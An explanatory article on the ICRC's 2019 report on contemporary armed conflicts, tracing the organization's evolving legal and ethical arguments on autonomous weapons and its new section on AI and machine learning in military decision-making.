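# The ICRC's 2019 Report on the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts: Autonomous Weapons and Artificial Intelligence

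## What is the report, and what had the ICRC said about autonomous weapons before it?

*International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2019) is a report by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organization based in Geneva. It is about international humanitarian law (IHL), which limits how wars are fought and protects people who do not, or no longer, take part in the fighting. The ICRC wrote the report for the 33rd International Conference of the Red Cross and Red Crescent, held in Geneva from 9 to 12 December 2019. In one section, the ICRC called for internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapon systems, which are weapons that, once activated, can select and attack targets without human intervention. The next section covers artificial intelligence (AI) and machine learning, which earlier reports in the series did not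 address.

The ICRC, founded in 1863, is legally an association under the Swiss Civil Code, but States gave it a mandate in the Geneva Conventions of 1949 to help people affected by armed conflict and to promote the law that protects them. It therefore considers itself neither an intergovernmental nor a non-governmental organization. Only States can change the law, but in *Our mandate and mission* the ICRC says that they adopted the first Geneva Convention, in 1864, on its initiative, and that it has urged governments ever since to adapt the law to new means of warfare.

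The ICRC meets those States at the International Conference, which normally takes place every four years. The conference brings together all parties to the Geneva Conventions (every State), the national Red Cross and Red Crescent societies (now 191), their international federation and the ICRC. The ICRC explains that each delegation has one vote and that observers, such as non-governmental organizations, have none. *About the International Conference* says that members try to adopt resolutions by consensus. They can also make pledges, and reporting on the outcome of resolutions and pledges is voluntary.

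The ICRC submitted its first "Challenges Report" in 2003 and others in 2007, 2011 and 2015. The 2019 report was the fifth, and the ICRC issued a sixth in 2024. The reports are not binding. They are meant to give an overview of the problems that current wars pose for the law, prompt discussion, and set out the ICRC's own views and plans. The 2019 report, numbered 33IC/19/9.7, is marked "For information", whereas two reports that the ICRC submitted to the Conference in 2015, on detention and on compliance with the law, were for "consideration and appropriate action".

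The 2019 conference version of the report discusses autonomous weapons on pages 22 to 24 and AI on pages 24 to 26, both in a chapter on the conduct of hostilities. The report's other subjects are urban warfare and sieges, cyber operations, weapons in outer space, displaced people, people with disabilities, access to education, non-State armed groups, terrorism and counterterrorism, climate and the environment, and ways to improve respect for the law.

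### The rules on attacks and on new weapons

Everything the ICRC has written about autonomous weapons draws on three rules on attacks. States wrote these rules into Additional Protocol I of 1977, a treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions and that over three-quarters of States have joined. The ICRC holds that the rules are also customary law, so they bind States that haven't joined the treaty and apply in civil wars as well as wars between States.

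Distinction means that a party to a conflict may attack combatants and military objectives but not civilians or civilian objects. An object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and if destroying, capturing or neutralizing it offers a definite military advantage. A party also may not attack soldiers who are *hors de combat* ("out of the fight"), for example because they are wounded or have surrendered. The law also forbids indiscriminate attacks, which include attacks with weapons that nobody can aim at a particular military objective or whose effects the user cannot keep within legal limits.

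Proportionality concerns civilians near a lawful target. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The law sets no formula for comparing the harm with the advantage, so someone has to weigh them case by case.

Under the rule of precautions, the people who plan or decide on an attack must take all feasible steps to avoid or at least minimize civilian harm, including in their choice of weapons and tactics. They must call off the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not a military one or that the harm would be excessive. In *International humanitarian law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2015), the fourth Challenges Report, the ICRC added that these decisions must be judged by the commander's view of the situation, given the information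 available at the time, and not in hindsight.

Article 36 of the same Protocol requires a State that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. Each State is responsible for its own legal review, and the ICRC (2016) remarked on the low level of implementation.

The last is the Martens Clause, named after a Russian delegate to the Hague Peace Conference of 1899. It provides that where no treaty covers a case, people are still protected by custom, the principles of humanity and "the dictates of public conscience". Versions of it appear in Article 1(2) of Additional Protocol I and the preamble to Additional Protocol II. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice called the clause an effective means of dealing with rapid changes in military technology. Lawyers disagree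 about whether it can make a weapon unlawful on its own. The ICRC has mainly used it as a legal basis for raising the ethical question of whether some decisions should stay with people even if a machine could make them within the rules.

### 2011: weapons that "learn or adapt"

The ICRC first raised the subject in the third Challenges Report, *International Humanitarian Law and the challenges of contemporary armed conflicts* (2011), where it takes up less than two pages. The report sorted new weapons into three classes. An operator activates, directs and fires remote-controlled weapons, such as armed drones, so responsibility clearly lies with the operator and the party he or she fights for. Automated weapons work on their own once people have placed them. The ICRC's examples were sentry guns, certain anti-vehicle mines, and sensor-fused munitions, which search for a type of object, such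 as a tank, and attack it when their sensors confirm a match. The ICRC reserved the word "autonomous" for a system that "can learn or adapt its functioning in response to changing circumstances", and wrote that nobody had yet turned such a system into a weapon.

The ICRC had legal doubts about the second class as well as the third. A sentry gun might ask an intruder for a password and fire if the answer is wrong. The ICRC asked how the gun would tell a civilian from a combatant, or an attacker from a wounded soldier, and what would happen to someone who did not understand the warning's language. The task looked harder still for truly autonomous weapons. The ICRC called writing software that could apply IHL "a monumental programming challenge that may well prove impossible", since the machine would have to tell a combatant from a hunter and judge proportionality in changing circumstances.

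The ICRC also gave the case for autonomous weapons. A robot does not lose comrades or act out of fear or self-interest, and human soldiers' record of obeying the law is "far from perfect, to say the least". In theory, a machine might behave more cautiously than a person, but there was no evidence yet that anyone could build such a machine. The ICRC left open the moral question of whether people may delegate life-and-death choices to machines, as well as the question of responsibility for war crimes. It proposed no rule, but asked for informed discussion and for restraint in deploying new technologies before anyone could guarantee respect for the law.

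The 2011 definition stayed in use for some time. Marco Sassóli's law journal article *Autonomous Weapons and International Humanitarian Law* (2014) still began from the "learn or adapt" wording.

### 2014: a new definition and a forum

By then the ICRC was moving to another definition. For a meeting it held in March 2014 with 21 States and 13 independent experts, it defined autonomous weapon systems as weapons that can independently select and attack targets (ICRC, 2014). It called selecting and attacking the "critical functions". A 2012 US Defense Department policy had similarly defined them as weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without a further human decision. Both definitions depend on which steps the weapon carries out unaided, so a fairly simple machine can qualify.

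One speaker at the meeting, whom the report does not name, defended a distinction similar to the old one, saying that automatic systems follow fixed rules while autonomous ones reason with probabilities and so behave less predictably. The same speaker expected future military systems to combine the two. Two years later the ICRC explained that it used a broad definition because many experts saw no clear technical difference between "highly automated" and "autonomous" weapons, and because both raised the same legal and ethical questions. The sentry gun of 2011, for example, has the same trouble with a wounded soldier whether or not it can learn. A broad definition also let States examine what made the weapons they already owned acceptable.

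The broad definition included the missile defences of warships, which few governments would consider giving up, so it could hardly serve as a list of weapons to ban. Anyone who adopted it still had to say which autonomous weapons were the problem, and under what conditions. Some participants in the debate therefore preferred a narrow definition limited to the weapons of greatest concern.

States had meanwhile taken up the debate under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty that bans or restricts particular weapons through separate protocols, for instance on incendiary weapons and on mines and booby-traps. The treaty has more than a hundred parties, who decide by consensus, so a single State can block a decision. In May 2014 they met in Geneva for four days, in the first intergovernmental meeting on autonomous weapons. According to *Autonomous weapons firmly on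 international agenda*, by Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that follows the talks, the main common ground was the need for "meaningful human control" over targeting and attack decisions.

The phrase had no agreed meaning. In its statement to the meeting, *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the ICRC asked whether the required level of human control was the same in all circumstances and how States would put it into practice. It also asked whether armed forces needed autonomy in the critical functions if an operator could do the same job by remote control. It told delegates that the concerns applied to existing technology as well as future technology.

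### 2015: the case for human control

The fourth Challenges Report, of October 2015, devotes about three and a half pages to autonomous weapons and drops the earlier division between automated and autonomous weapons. It uses "autonomous weapon systems" as an umbrella term for any weapon, on land, at sea or in the air, with autonomy in its critical functions. These functions are selecting a target (searching for, detecting, identifying and tracking it) and attacking it (using force against, neutralizing, damaging or destroying it). The term excludes drones that a human operator controls remotely.

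The ICRC's definition of autonomous weapons covered many weapons already in service. Its examples were air and missile defences, "active protection" systems that shield vehicles from incoming fire, sentry guns, loitering munitions (which circle over an area in search of a target) and armed underwater vehicles. The ICRC noted that most of them had narrow tasks, attacked objects rather than people, worked in simple surroundings and were supervised by a human in real time. Many ran autonomously only for fixed periods, when someone switched that mode on. Sentry guns were a doubtful example, because the ICRC wrote in 2016 that those in use apparently still needed an operator to start an attack by remote control, which would mean they were capable of autonomy but not used that way.

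The argument began with the rules of distinction, proportionality and precautions in attack. To comply with distinction, a weapon working alone would have to recognize military objectives, combatants and people *hors de combat*. For proportionality, it would have to sense and weigh all the circumstances that bear on expected civilian harm and military advantage. For precautions, it would have to detect that an attack had become unlawful and stop. The ICRC had "serious doubts" that anyone could, in the foreseeable future, develop and use weapons that could do all this except in very narrow scenarios and very simple surroundings. It concluded that people would have to keep overall control or oversight of how targets are selected and attacked, to a degree that depended on the weapon, its task, its targets and its surroundings.

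That passage contains two claims. The first is a forecast about robotics, which better technology could prove wrong. The second is that these are "inherently qualitative assessments" that will continue to require human judgement. If so, a more capable machine would change little. The ICRC did not choose between the two claims in 2015, but by April 2016 it leaned towards the second, writing that the rules are addressed to human combatants and that their obligations "cannot be transferred to a machine".

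The ICRC next addressed legal review, in which a reviewer has to judge whether a weapon can comply with the law in all the circumstances in which its owner intends and expects to use it. To do this, the reviewer must be able to foresee what the weapon will do. This gets harder the more freely a weapon determines its own actions in a complex environment, and no standard methods existed for testing such weapons. The ICRC concluded that if a weapon's performance is unpredictable, the risk may be too high to allow its use at all, or people may have to take back control over the critical functions, "limiting or even obviating the weapon's autonomy".

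The ICRC later illustrated the point with two cases. A stationary missile defence system has one task and one kind of target, and operates for a limited time in uncluttered surroundings, so a reviewer may well find it predictable enough. A reviewer may find that a mobile weapon is not predictable enough if it searches for various targets across a wide, cluttered area for a long time. This part of the argument has held up better than the forecasts about programming because it depends on what a reviewer can know about a weapon, without any assumption about how capable the weapon is.

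On accountability the ICRC reported a disagreement. Some people feared an "accountability gap" if an autonomous weapon broke the law, because no human being had chosen the target. Others answered that somebody always decides to deploy the weapon, and that this person can be held responsible. The ICRC then went through the candidates:

- A programmer who deliberately builds a weapon to commit war crimes is criminally liable. One who does not may have had no idea where, years later, a commander would use it, and so may lack the knowledge or intent that criminal law requires.
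- A commander is liable for using the weapon unlawfully, for example by sending an anti-personnel autonomous weapon that cannot recognize civilians into a populated area. Commanders who knowingly deploy a weapon whose effects they cannot predict may also be liable for the violations that follow, if a court finds the decision reckless.
- A State answers for violations by its armed forces, and could also be liable for harm from a weapon it had failed to test or review properly.
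- Manufacturers, and programmers again, could face claims under product liability law for faulty programming or malfunctions.

Any accountability gap would concern individual criminal guilt, since states can be responsible without anyone having meant harm. It would arise mostly when a commander had good reason to think the weapon reliable, it struck civilians anyway, and nobody was reckless. In 2015 the ICRC called it "unclear" how responsibility could be attributed for unpredictable acts of this kind. Half a year later it sounded less worried, writing that there "might not be an accountability gap" so long as a human took part in the decision to deploy.

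The fourth step applied even if autonomous weapons could comply with IHL. The ICRC asked, in the terms of the Martens Clause, whether humanity and public conscience could accept a machine deciding who lives and who dies with no person involved. As autonomy grows, people end up so far from the attack in time and space that the machine's decision replaces theirs. Some participants at the 2014 expert meeting had objected more sharply that how people are killed matters even when they are lawful targets, and that respect for human dignity requires a person to take the decision. As evidence of public conscience, the ICRC cited debates among States, experts, civil society and the public, which had revealed "a sense of deep discomfort" with weapons beyond human control. These debates are weak evidence of what humanity at large believes, and the ICRC did not say that the Martens Clause already prohibited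 autonomous weapons.

It ended by calling for "meaningful human control over the use of force". Government experts at the CCW broadly agreed that people must keep "meaningful, appropriate or effective" control, but this wording left much open.

The ICRC's requests to States were modest. It asked them to take "concrete steps to prevent the loss of human control" but did not say which steps. Its one specific request was to States that had deployed autonomous weapons or were developing them. It encouraged them to share how they made sure the weapons could be used lawfully and what limits and conditions they set, including the level of human control. In *Autonomous weapon systems* (2015), its statement to the CCW that April, the ICRC was more explicit, saying it was "not at this time calling for a ban, nor a moratorium". It wanted States to consider the legal and ethical issues before developing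 or deploying the weapons further, to share their legal reviews as far as possible, and to agree on a framework for deciding what makes human control meaningful or adequate.

In a May 2021 position paper, the ICRC (2021) wrote that it had urged States since 2015 to establish "internationally agreed limits" on autonomous weapons. But the section on these weapons in the 2015 Challenges Report contains no such call. The closest it comes is a remark that experience with existing weapons could help show where the limits of autonomy should lie.

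## What does the report say about autonomous weapons, and what changed from 2015?

In the 2019 report, the ICRC called for "internationally agreed limits" on autonomous weapons, citing the nature of these weapons and the risk of losing control over the use of force. The report's section on autonomous weapons is about two pages long, and much of the detail behind it is in other documents. The ethical argument draws on the ICRC's *Ethics and autonomous weapon systems* (2018), which followed a meeting with outside experts in August 2017. The technical background is in the ICRC's *Autonomy, artificial intelligence and robotics* (2019), which followed a similar meeting with specialists in robotics and AI.

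### A weapon that triggers its own attack

The ICRC kept its 2015 definition of autonomous weapons but added an explanation of why autonomy in selecting and attacking targets matters. An autonomous weapon "self-initiates, or triggers" an attack when its sensors detect something that matches a generalized target profile, which is a description of a type of target, such as its shape or radar signature. The user therefore does not know exactly what the weapon will hit, or when or where, though the degree of uncertainty varies.

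The ICRC's earlier ethics report explained this with armoured vehicles. A person firing an ordinary weapon chooses a specific vehicle, at a specific street corner, at that moment, whereas a person activating an autonomous weapon supplies a technical signature for armoured vehicles, an area measured in square kilometres and a period measured in minutes or hours. A more detailed signature narrows the type of vehicle but still does not identify a specific one. Distance and delay alone do not remove the user's choice of target. The user of a cruise missile has chosen the target and the time, even though the missile may fly a long way before it hits anything.

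In 2015 the ICRC contrasted autonomous weapons with remote-controlled drones. The 2019 report instead distinguishes them by what the user knows about the attack. This connects the definition to the law, because people can hardly judge whether an attack is lawful if they don't know its circumstances. It also makes clear that a weapon can raise this problem without sophisticated software. For example, the US Defense Department's law of war manual, which the ICRC cited in 2018, describes mines as "rudimentary autonomous weapons".

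### Who must apply the rules, and when

The ICRC's legal argument starts from the position that the people who plan, decide on and carry out military operations must fulfil the duties in the rules on attacks, and that only people can comply with these rules or be held responsible for breaking them. That position alone would settle little about autonomous weapons, since a commander who switches one on is also a person applying the law.

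The ICRC therefore added that combatants must make the assessments required by distinction, proportionality and precautions "reasonably proximate in time to the attack", because these rules depend on the circumstances both when someone decides to attack and during the attack. It also added that any planning assumptions they rely on must still hold when the strike takes place. This means commanders or operators must keep enough control over a weapon to make judgements about the particular situation.

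An imaginary case shows what is at stake. A commander launches a loitering weapon to strike air-defence radars anywhere within 400 square kilometres during the next six hours. Its target profile is a set of radio signals that the enemy's radars emit. (Israel Aerospace Industries sells a weapon of this general kind, the Harpy, but the figures and events here are invented.)

At launch the commander knows the profile, the boundaries, the time limit and the power of the warhead. Intelligence may show where the radars stood that morning and how many civilians live nearby. The commander concludes that the radars are military objectives and that the likely civilian harm would not be excessive. Nobody knows which radar the weapon will hit, or whether it will do so in ten minutes or in five hours. By the fourth hour, several things may have changed:

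- The crew of a mobile radar has parked it beside a clinic, so a strike would kill far more civilians than the commander expected.
- The air raid that the radar threatened is over. Destroying the radar now brings less military advantage, and civilian harm that was proportionate at launch may have become excessive.
- The commander's own side has captured the radar and is testing it, so it is no longer a military objective.

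The radar's signal is the same in all three cases, and the weapon attacks as its designers intended. But the commander's judgement was based on a situation that no longer exists. An operator who could see the area and had a link to the weapon might have called off the strike. A shorter flight over empty desert would have made such a change less likely. The ICRC made a similar comparison in 2018, between a weapon that flies for ten minutes and one that loiters for two days.

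### Control at three stages

People can exercise control while they develop and test a weapon, when they decide to activate it, and while it operates. The ICRC considered activation and operation the most important stages for complying with the rules on attacks. Developers can build in a time limit or an abort function and test whether it works, but control in design is not sufficient because circumstances can change after the design is finished. In the example of the radar-hunting weapon, someone parked a radar beside a clinic long after the designers had finished their work.

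Others made the same distinction. At the CCW in March 2019, Richard Moyes of the campaign group Article 36 (2019) said that "control by design" relates to how a system functions in the abstract, and contrasted it with "control in use". Emily Defina, an ICRC legal adviser, later wrote in Grounded Curiosity's *Operationalising human control* that earlier human input cannot replace the user's control at the point of use, including during a specific attack.

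*Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019), which the ICRC delivered to the CCW's group of governmental experts on 26 March, describes what human control over an autonomous weapon in use would involve. People would supervise both the weapon and the target area and be able to intervene. The weapon would be predictable and reliable. Its users would restrict its task, its targets, the environment it is used in, how long it operates and how far it moves.

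Each of these has weaknesses. Supervisors need an up-to-date picture of events, a working link and enough time to act, and even then they may trust the machine too much. Some missile defences fire faster than a person can react, so a supervisor may only be able to prevent the next mistake. The ICRC's technical report defines reliability as how often a system fails, and predictability as how it will perform in a particular circumstance. The radar-hunting weapon could be perfectly reliable and still hit something its user had not foreseen. Restrictions on time and area reduce this uncertainty, but the ICRC told the experts in March that restrictions alone would generally not be enough because most battlefields are so unpredictable.

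The 2019 report reaches one firm legal conclusion about a type of autonomous weapon, which is that a weapon that is "unsupervised, unpredictable and unconstrained in time and space" would be unlawful because people could not make the judgements that the rules require. This rules out little that anyone had publicly said they wanted. The quoted phrase comes from a second speech to the experts, the ICRC's *Statement of the International Committee of the Red Cross* (2019) of 27 March. In that speech, the ICRC noted that many States already thought such weapons almost certainly unlawful and that many had said they did not intend to develop them.

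The harder cases are weapons with only one or two of these features, such as the radar-hunting weapon if it has a time limit and a boundary but no supervisor. The ICRC asked, without answering, how much supervision and ability to deactivate these weapons need, how predictable they must be in the place where they are used, and what limits should apply to their tasks, targets, area and hours of operation. It acknowledged that existing law does "not provide all the answers", which was one of its reasons for asking States to agree on limits.

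### The ethical argument

The other reason was that a purely legal approach leaves out ethical concerns. The ICRC wrote that moral responsibility and human dignity both depend on human agency in decisions to use force. The ethics report gives the full reasoning. For the ICRC, agency requires a direct connection between what the user intends and what happens in a specific attack, so it is not enough that people developed the weapon and switched it on.

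Moral responsibility requires someone who can justify the attack as well as explain it. If an autonomous weapon kills a group of soldiers, its user can say that they matched the target profile, but may have no reason for killing those soldiers in that situation. A person with an enemy soldier in their sights can decide not to shoot, even if the law permits it. Christof Heyns, then the UN Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, argued to the CCW in 2016 that letting machines decide when to use force against people violates their dignity because it reduces them to objects.

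All these concerns are strongest for anti-personnel autonomous weapons, which target people directly. The ICRC wrote in 2019 that the principles of humanity "may demand" limits or prohibitions on particular types of autonomous weapon, or on their use in certain environments, but it did not call for a ban on any type.

Supporters of autonomous weapons answer that results matter more, and that more precise weapons would spare civilians. The ICRC replied that there was no evidence to settle this claim, and that any benefit would depend on the circumstances, whereas the concern about dignity is universal. This reply is incomplete, because if good evidence did appear, someone would have to weigh the lives of civilians against the dignity of the soldiers under attack, and the ICRC did not say how. It is also not obvious that a soldier killed by a shell aimed at a trench dies with more dignity than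 one killed by an autonomous weapon, though the ICRC could say that the gunner at least chose the place and the moment.

The ethics report also has better evidence of public opinion than the "deep discomfort" the ICRC cited in 2015. In a 2017 Ipsos poll of 11,500 people in 25 countries, 56% opposed autonomous weapons and 24% supported them. Opposition ranged from 31% in India to 69% in Russia. The ICRC warned that public opinion may differ from public conscience. The 2019 report's section on autonomous weapons mentions neither the polls nor public conscience.

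### What changed from 2015

| Point | ICRC in 2015 | ICRC in 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Contrast with other weapons | A person operates an armed drone's critical functions remotely | The user of another weapon chooses the specific target, time and place |
| Main legal argument | "Serious doubts" that anyone can programme a weapon to apply the rules | People must apply the rules, reasonably close in time to the attack |
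| Accountability | Three paragraphs on programmers, commanders, States and manufacturers | Two sentences: people and parties to conflicts remain responsible |
| Ethics | Public conscience and machines making life-and-death decisions | Agency, moral responsibility and dignity, above all for anti-personnel weapons |
| Standard of control | "Meaningful human control" | Enough control to make "context-specific" judgements |
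| Request to States | Take "concrete steps" and share experience | Agree on international limits |

The biggest change is in the emphasis of the legal argument, which shifted from the limits of machines to the duties of people. The ICRC had already written in 2015 that the rules call for "unique human reasoning and judgement", but in the middle of a passage about the difficulty of programming. In 2019 it put human duties first, and the section does not mention the programming problem.

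The report's short discussion of accountability fits this change, because the people who must make the legal judgements are also the obvious people to hold responsible. But a commander could still reasonably trust a weapon that then unexpectedly kills civilians, and the 2019 report does not discuss this hard case from 2015.

The section no longer uses the phrase "meaningful human control", though the ICRC still used it in its speech of 27 March. The new wording is more useful because it specifies what control is for. In the radar example, one can at least ask whether the commander was able to judge the situation at the time of the strike.

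The call for limits was new to the Challenges Reports, but the ICRC had written in its report on a March 2016 expert meeting that it had called on States to set limits on autonomy in weapons. In 2019 it still did not say what form the limits should take. On 27 March it had described options to States, including a treaty, a political declaration and a code of conduct, without choosing one. It had also asked whether States should require direct or remote control over all weapons, with exceptions, or take the far more permissive approach of allowing autonomous weapons under meaningful human control, with specific prohibitions.

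The new argument makes the foundation of the ICRC's position independent of progress in AI. If the law requires a person to judge an attack, that duty remains even if a machine judges better than people. The ICRC likewise wrote that its main ethical concerns "transcend technology".

Better technology could affect where the limits should fall. If the radar-hunting weapon could recognize a clinic and break off its attack, the commander could rely for longer on the assumption made at launch that no strike would hit a radar beside a clinic. The case for constant supervision would then be weaker. But the ICRC still had technical doubts. In August 2019, two months before the Challenges Report, it repeated that autonomous weapons could probably comply with the law only in "the narrowest of scenarios and the simplest of environments".

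### Is a judgement at activation enough?

The main objection comes from the United States. In *Implementing International Humanitarian Law in the Use of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2019), a working paper for the same CCW expert group, it agreed with the ICRC that the rules impose duties on combatants, not machines. But it concluded that a commander can often fulfil those duties when activating the weapon, without knowing the specific target.

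In the first case the United States considered, an operator identifies an enemy anti-aircraft missile system and fires a missile that uses a library of radar signals to find its way to the target. The technology resembles that of the radar-hunting weapon, but the operator has chosen what to hit, so the United States saw no new legal issue. The ICRC's definition leads to much the same result.

The disagreement is about weapons that strike targets their user did not know of at activation. The United States gave two examples: an active protection system that shoots down incoming projectiles, and a field of anti-tank mines in a mountain pass. It argued that the commander can satisfy each of the three rules:

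- For distinction, the commander intends to attack only military objectives, and the weapon is reliable enough to hit only those.
- For proportionality, the commander judges that the risk to civilians from activating the weapon is not excessive compared with the expected military advantage.
- For precautions, the commander uses feasible measures such as warnings, monitoring and self-destruct mechanisms.

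The United States went further, suggesting that using an autonomous weapon might itself be a precaution commanders should take if the weapon were more discriminating than a minefield or artillery fire. It considered existing law a "comprehensive framework". In *Human-Machine Interaction in the Development, Deployment and Use of Emerging Technologies* (2018), the United States had described its standard as "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" and argued that weapons that do what commanders intend help them comply with the law.

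Some legal scholars had disputed the case against autonomous weapons for years. Michael Schmitt of the US Naval War College argued in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and IHL* (2013) that the weapons are not unlawful in themselves, although some uses of them would be. He was replying to a 2012 Human Rights Watch report that criticized the weapons. He developed the argument with Jeffrey Thurnher in *Out of the loop*.

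The ICRC gave its fullest answer in a speech on 26 March, two days before the date on the US paper. It relied on the duty in Article 57 of Additional Protocol I to call off an attack, where feasible, once it turns out to breach distinction or proportionality. The United States has not joined the Protocol, but the ICRC regards this duty as customary law too. The duty continues after the decision to attack, so judging the attack's legality only at activation is not enough. The ICRC concluded that using a weapon that nobody can call off would probably be unlawful if circumstances were reasonably likely to change enough to make the attack illegal. This risk grows the longer the weapon operates and the more its surroundings vary.

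The United States notes in its paper that activating a weapon might not be an "attack", which helps the ICRC's case. If the attack comes later, when the weapon fires, it is harder to see why a judgement at activation should be enough. The treaty definition of a military objective also refers to "the circumstances ruling at the time".

But the duty to cancel an attack covers only what is feasible, and the ICRC acknowledged that autonomy may make some precautions unfeasible. Article 57 also does not say that a person must judge each strike shortly before it happens. The ICRC inferred this, and anti-tank mines pose a problem for the inference, because armies may lawfully lay them long before any tank arrives. When most States decided that anti-personnel mines were unacceptable, partly because they stay active indefinitely, they agreed on a new treaty in 1997. The mine precedent therefore supports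 the ICRC's call for new limits better than its claim that existing law already contains them.

The ICRC never specified how close in time "reasonably proximate" is. The phrase could mean seconds for a missile defence system and perhaps hours for a deep-sea weapon, or it could rule out the deep-sea weapon altogether. The ICRC told the experts in March that the limits on time and area "required by IHL" needed further clarity.

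A day later, the ICRC asked whether operators must be able to predict with high certainty that a weapon will attack "a specific target at a specific point in time". Hardly any autonomous weapon would meet that requirement, because by the ICRC's own account users do not know exactly what the weapon will attack or when. Several governments also stressed in 2019 and 2020 that the application of IHL to autonomous weapons needed more work, according to SIPRI (2021), a peace research institute in Stockholm that began a year-long study of the subject in early 2020.

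## What does the report say about artificial intelligence and machine learning?

The 2019 report was the first in the series with a section on AI. The 2011 report had mentioned artificial intelligence only as something a truly autonomous weapon would need. The new section fills little more than a page (pages 31 and 32 of the published edition). It condenses the ICRC's twelve-page paper *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, dated 6 June 2019.

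The ICRC described AI systems as computer programs for tasks that require cognition, planning, reasoning or learning. In machine learning, a type of AI, the training data determine how the software works, so nobody writes its rules in advance.

### Three uses in war

The ICRC identified three overlapping uses of AI. One is to control military hardware, especially uncrewed aircraft, vehicles and vessels. Software for "automatic target recognition", which looks for objects such as tanks in sensor data, could become the basis of future autonomous weapons. The ICRC expected such software to make the weapons less predictable.

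Another use is in cyber and information operations. AI could search an enemy's computers for weaknesses, or defend a network while counter-attacking, which could make attacks faster and more numerous. In the June paper, the ICRC said some of these programs might count as "digital autonomous weapons". AI can also produce fake text, recordings and pictures, and the ICRC feared that these could lead to civilians being arrested, ill-treated, attacked or denied essential services.

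The third use, which the ICRC thought was perhaps the most far-reaching, is in decision-making. Decision-support systems analyse data from many sources to identify people and objects, assess "patterns of life", recommend actions or predict events. Commanders might use them to decide whom or what to attack, whom to detain and for how long, and what strategy to follow, even on nuclear weapons. But the ICRC still called autonomous weapons its "immediate concern".

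### How AI and autonomous weapons overlap

The ICRC's definition of an autonomous weapon does not depend on what software the weapon runs. Existing air defences with autonomous modes generally follow simple, fixed rules. Conversely, a drone can use machine learning to navigate while a person does all the targeting.

| Example | Uses AI? | Autonomous weapon? |
|---|---|---|
| Air defence system that fires by fixed rules | No | Yes |
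| Loitering munition that recognizes tanks by machine learning and attacks them unaided | Yes | Yes |
| Drone that navigates by machine learning while a person chooses and attacks targets | Yes | No |
| Machine-learning software that recommends targets to an officer | Yes | No |

The same recognition software could run in a loitering munition or on an officer's screen. In its June paper, the ICRC distinguished these uses by what starts the attack. An AI system that starts it directly is in effect an autonomous weapon, but one that only advises a person is not.

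This distinction can mean little in practice. Suppose software lists 180 buildings and an officer approves an attack on each one after twenty seconds. The software counts as decision support because a person approved every attack, but the officer may know only what the software displayed about each building.

### Decisions at "human speed"

The ICRC proposed a "human-centred approach", in which people keep control and judgement wherever AI is used for tasks or decisions that may have serious consequences for people's lives and that are governed by specific rules of IHL. This follows from the argument that people, not machines, must apply the law, and it covers decisions such as detention as well as attacks. AI should inform and improve human decisions rather than replace them. Systems may need to support decisions at "human speed" rather than accelerate them to "machine speed" so that people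 can play a meaningful part.

Armed forces want these systems largely because they hope to decide faster than their enemies. A force that slows down when its enemies do not may put itself at a disadvantage, a problem the 2019 report does not discuss. In the June paper, the ICRC acknowledged an "inherent tension" between developing AI to do human tasks and keeping people central. The ICRC wanted internationally agreed limits on autonomous weapons, but in the 2019 report it did not ask States for new rules on decision support.

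The ICRC added that human control would not be enough by itself. AI systems should also be predictable, reliable and free of bias in their design and use, and people should be able to understand how the systems reach their outputs. The June paper explains why machine learning makes each of these requirements difficult to meet.

A machine-learning system builds its own rules from data, so even its developer may not know what it has learned. It may respond differently to the same situation at different times, and its behaviour can change further if it keeps learning after deployment. Users often cannot find out why it produced a particular output, which makes a mistaken recommendation hard to spot. Bias can come from training data that are scarce, poor in quality or unrepresentative, and good data on war are hard to get.

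Enemies will also try to deceive the software. The ICRC cited an experiment in which researchers 3D-printed a turtle that an image classifier took for a rifle, and a baseball that it took for an espresso. A classifier can make mistakes like these, which a person would be unlikely to make, because it sorts images without understanding what the objects in them are.

### Why a human decision may not be enough

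All three of these extra requirements concern the AI system. The June paper also lists four problems with the people who use it, which the report's AI section leaves out:

- They may not know what state the system is in when they need to intervene.
- They may have too little time to intervene effectively.
- They may trust the system too much, which researchers call automation bias.
- They may shift responsibility for the decision onto the system, which the ICRC called a "moral buffer".

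The report's remark about "human speed" partly addresses the second of the four problems, but the section is weaker for leaving out the other three. A government could read it and conclude that an officer's approval is enough human control, when the four problems explain how someone could approve every strike while exercising hardly any judgement.

The section also leaves out the June paper's warning about an increasing "personalization of warfare". Armed forces could combine a person's communications, social media posts, biometric data and other records, and use an algorithm to determine whether that person is a lawful target or predict what they will do next. The ICRC compared this with the personalization of civilian services. It also likened software for detention decisions in war to the risk scores that police and courts use for arrest, bail and sentencing, which critics had already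 faulted for bias and inaccuracy.

The 2019 texts warn that algorithmic analyses might lead to worse decisions and violations of the law. In the 2021 version of the paper, also titled *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, the ICRC instead attributed that risk to "over-reliance" on the analyses, a small edit that moved the emphasis towards the user.

### Checking software before use

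A separate part of the 2019 report (pages 34 and 35) deals with the legal review that Article 36 requires for new weapons. The ICRC wrote that a review should cover software as well as hardware, including software that "supports decision-making processes for use of that weapon system".

Reviewers must reject an autonomous weapon or restrict its use unless they are satisfied that its design and method of use will not prevent a commander from exercising the judgement that IHL requires. The June paper applies the same principle to decision support, saying that the design and use of any AI system in attacks must enable combatants to make their legal judgements.

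Machine learning makes such reviews harder. The ICRC wrote that nobody can simulate in advance how an unpredictable system will interact with changing surroundings. The commander also may not understand how the system reaches its outputs. The ICRC therefore thought States might need to start reviews earlier, hold them at shorter intervals and repeat them during development. It also called for new testing standards and asked States to share their results where feasible.

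These proposals would help reviewers find faults that tests can reveal, but would help little with behaviour that appears only in war. The reviewer's main remedy for such behaviour is still to forbid or restrict the use. The wording covers software that supports the use of a particular weapon, but it is less clear whether it covers a program that suggests targets for an entire air campaign.

### Later ICRC guidance on decision support

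By 2024 the ICRC regarded decision support as one of the most widespread military uses of AI. In that year's Challenges Report, the ICRC discussed it much more fully and returned to the subject of automation bias, which it said was strongest under stress. It warned that someone might launch an attack because of a system's output without assessing whether the attack was lawful, and so become a "human rubber stamp".

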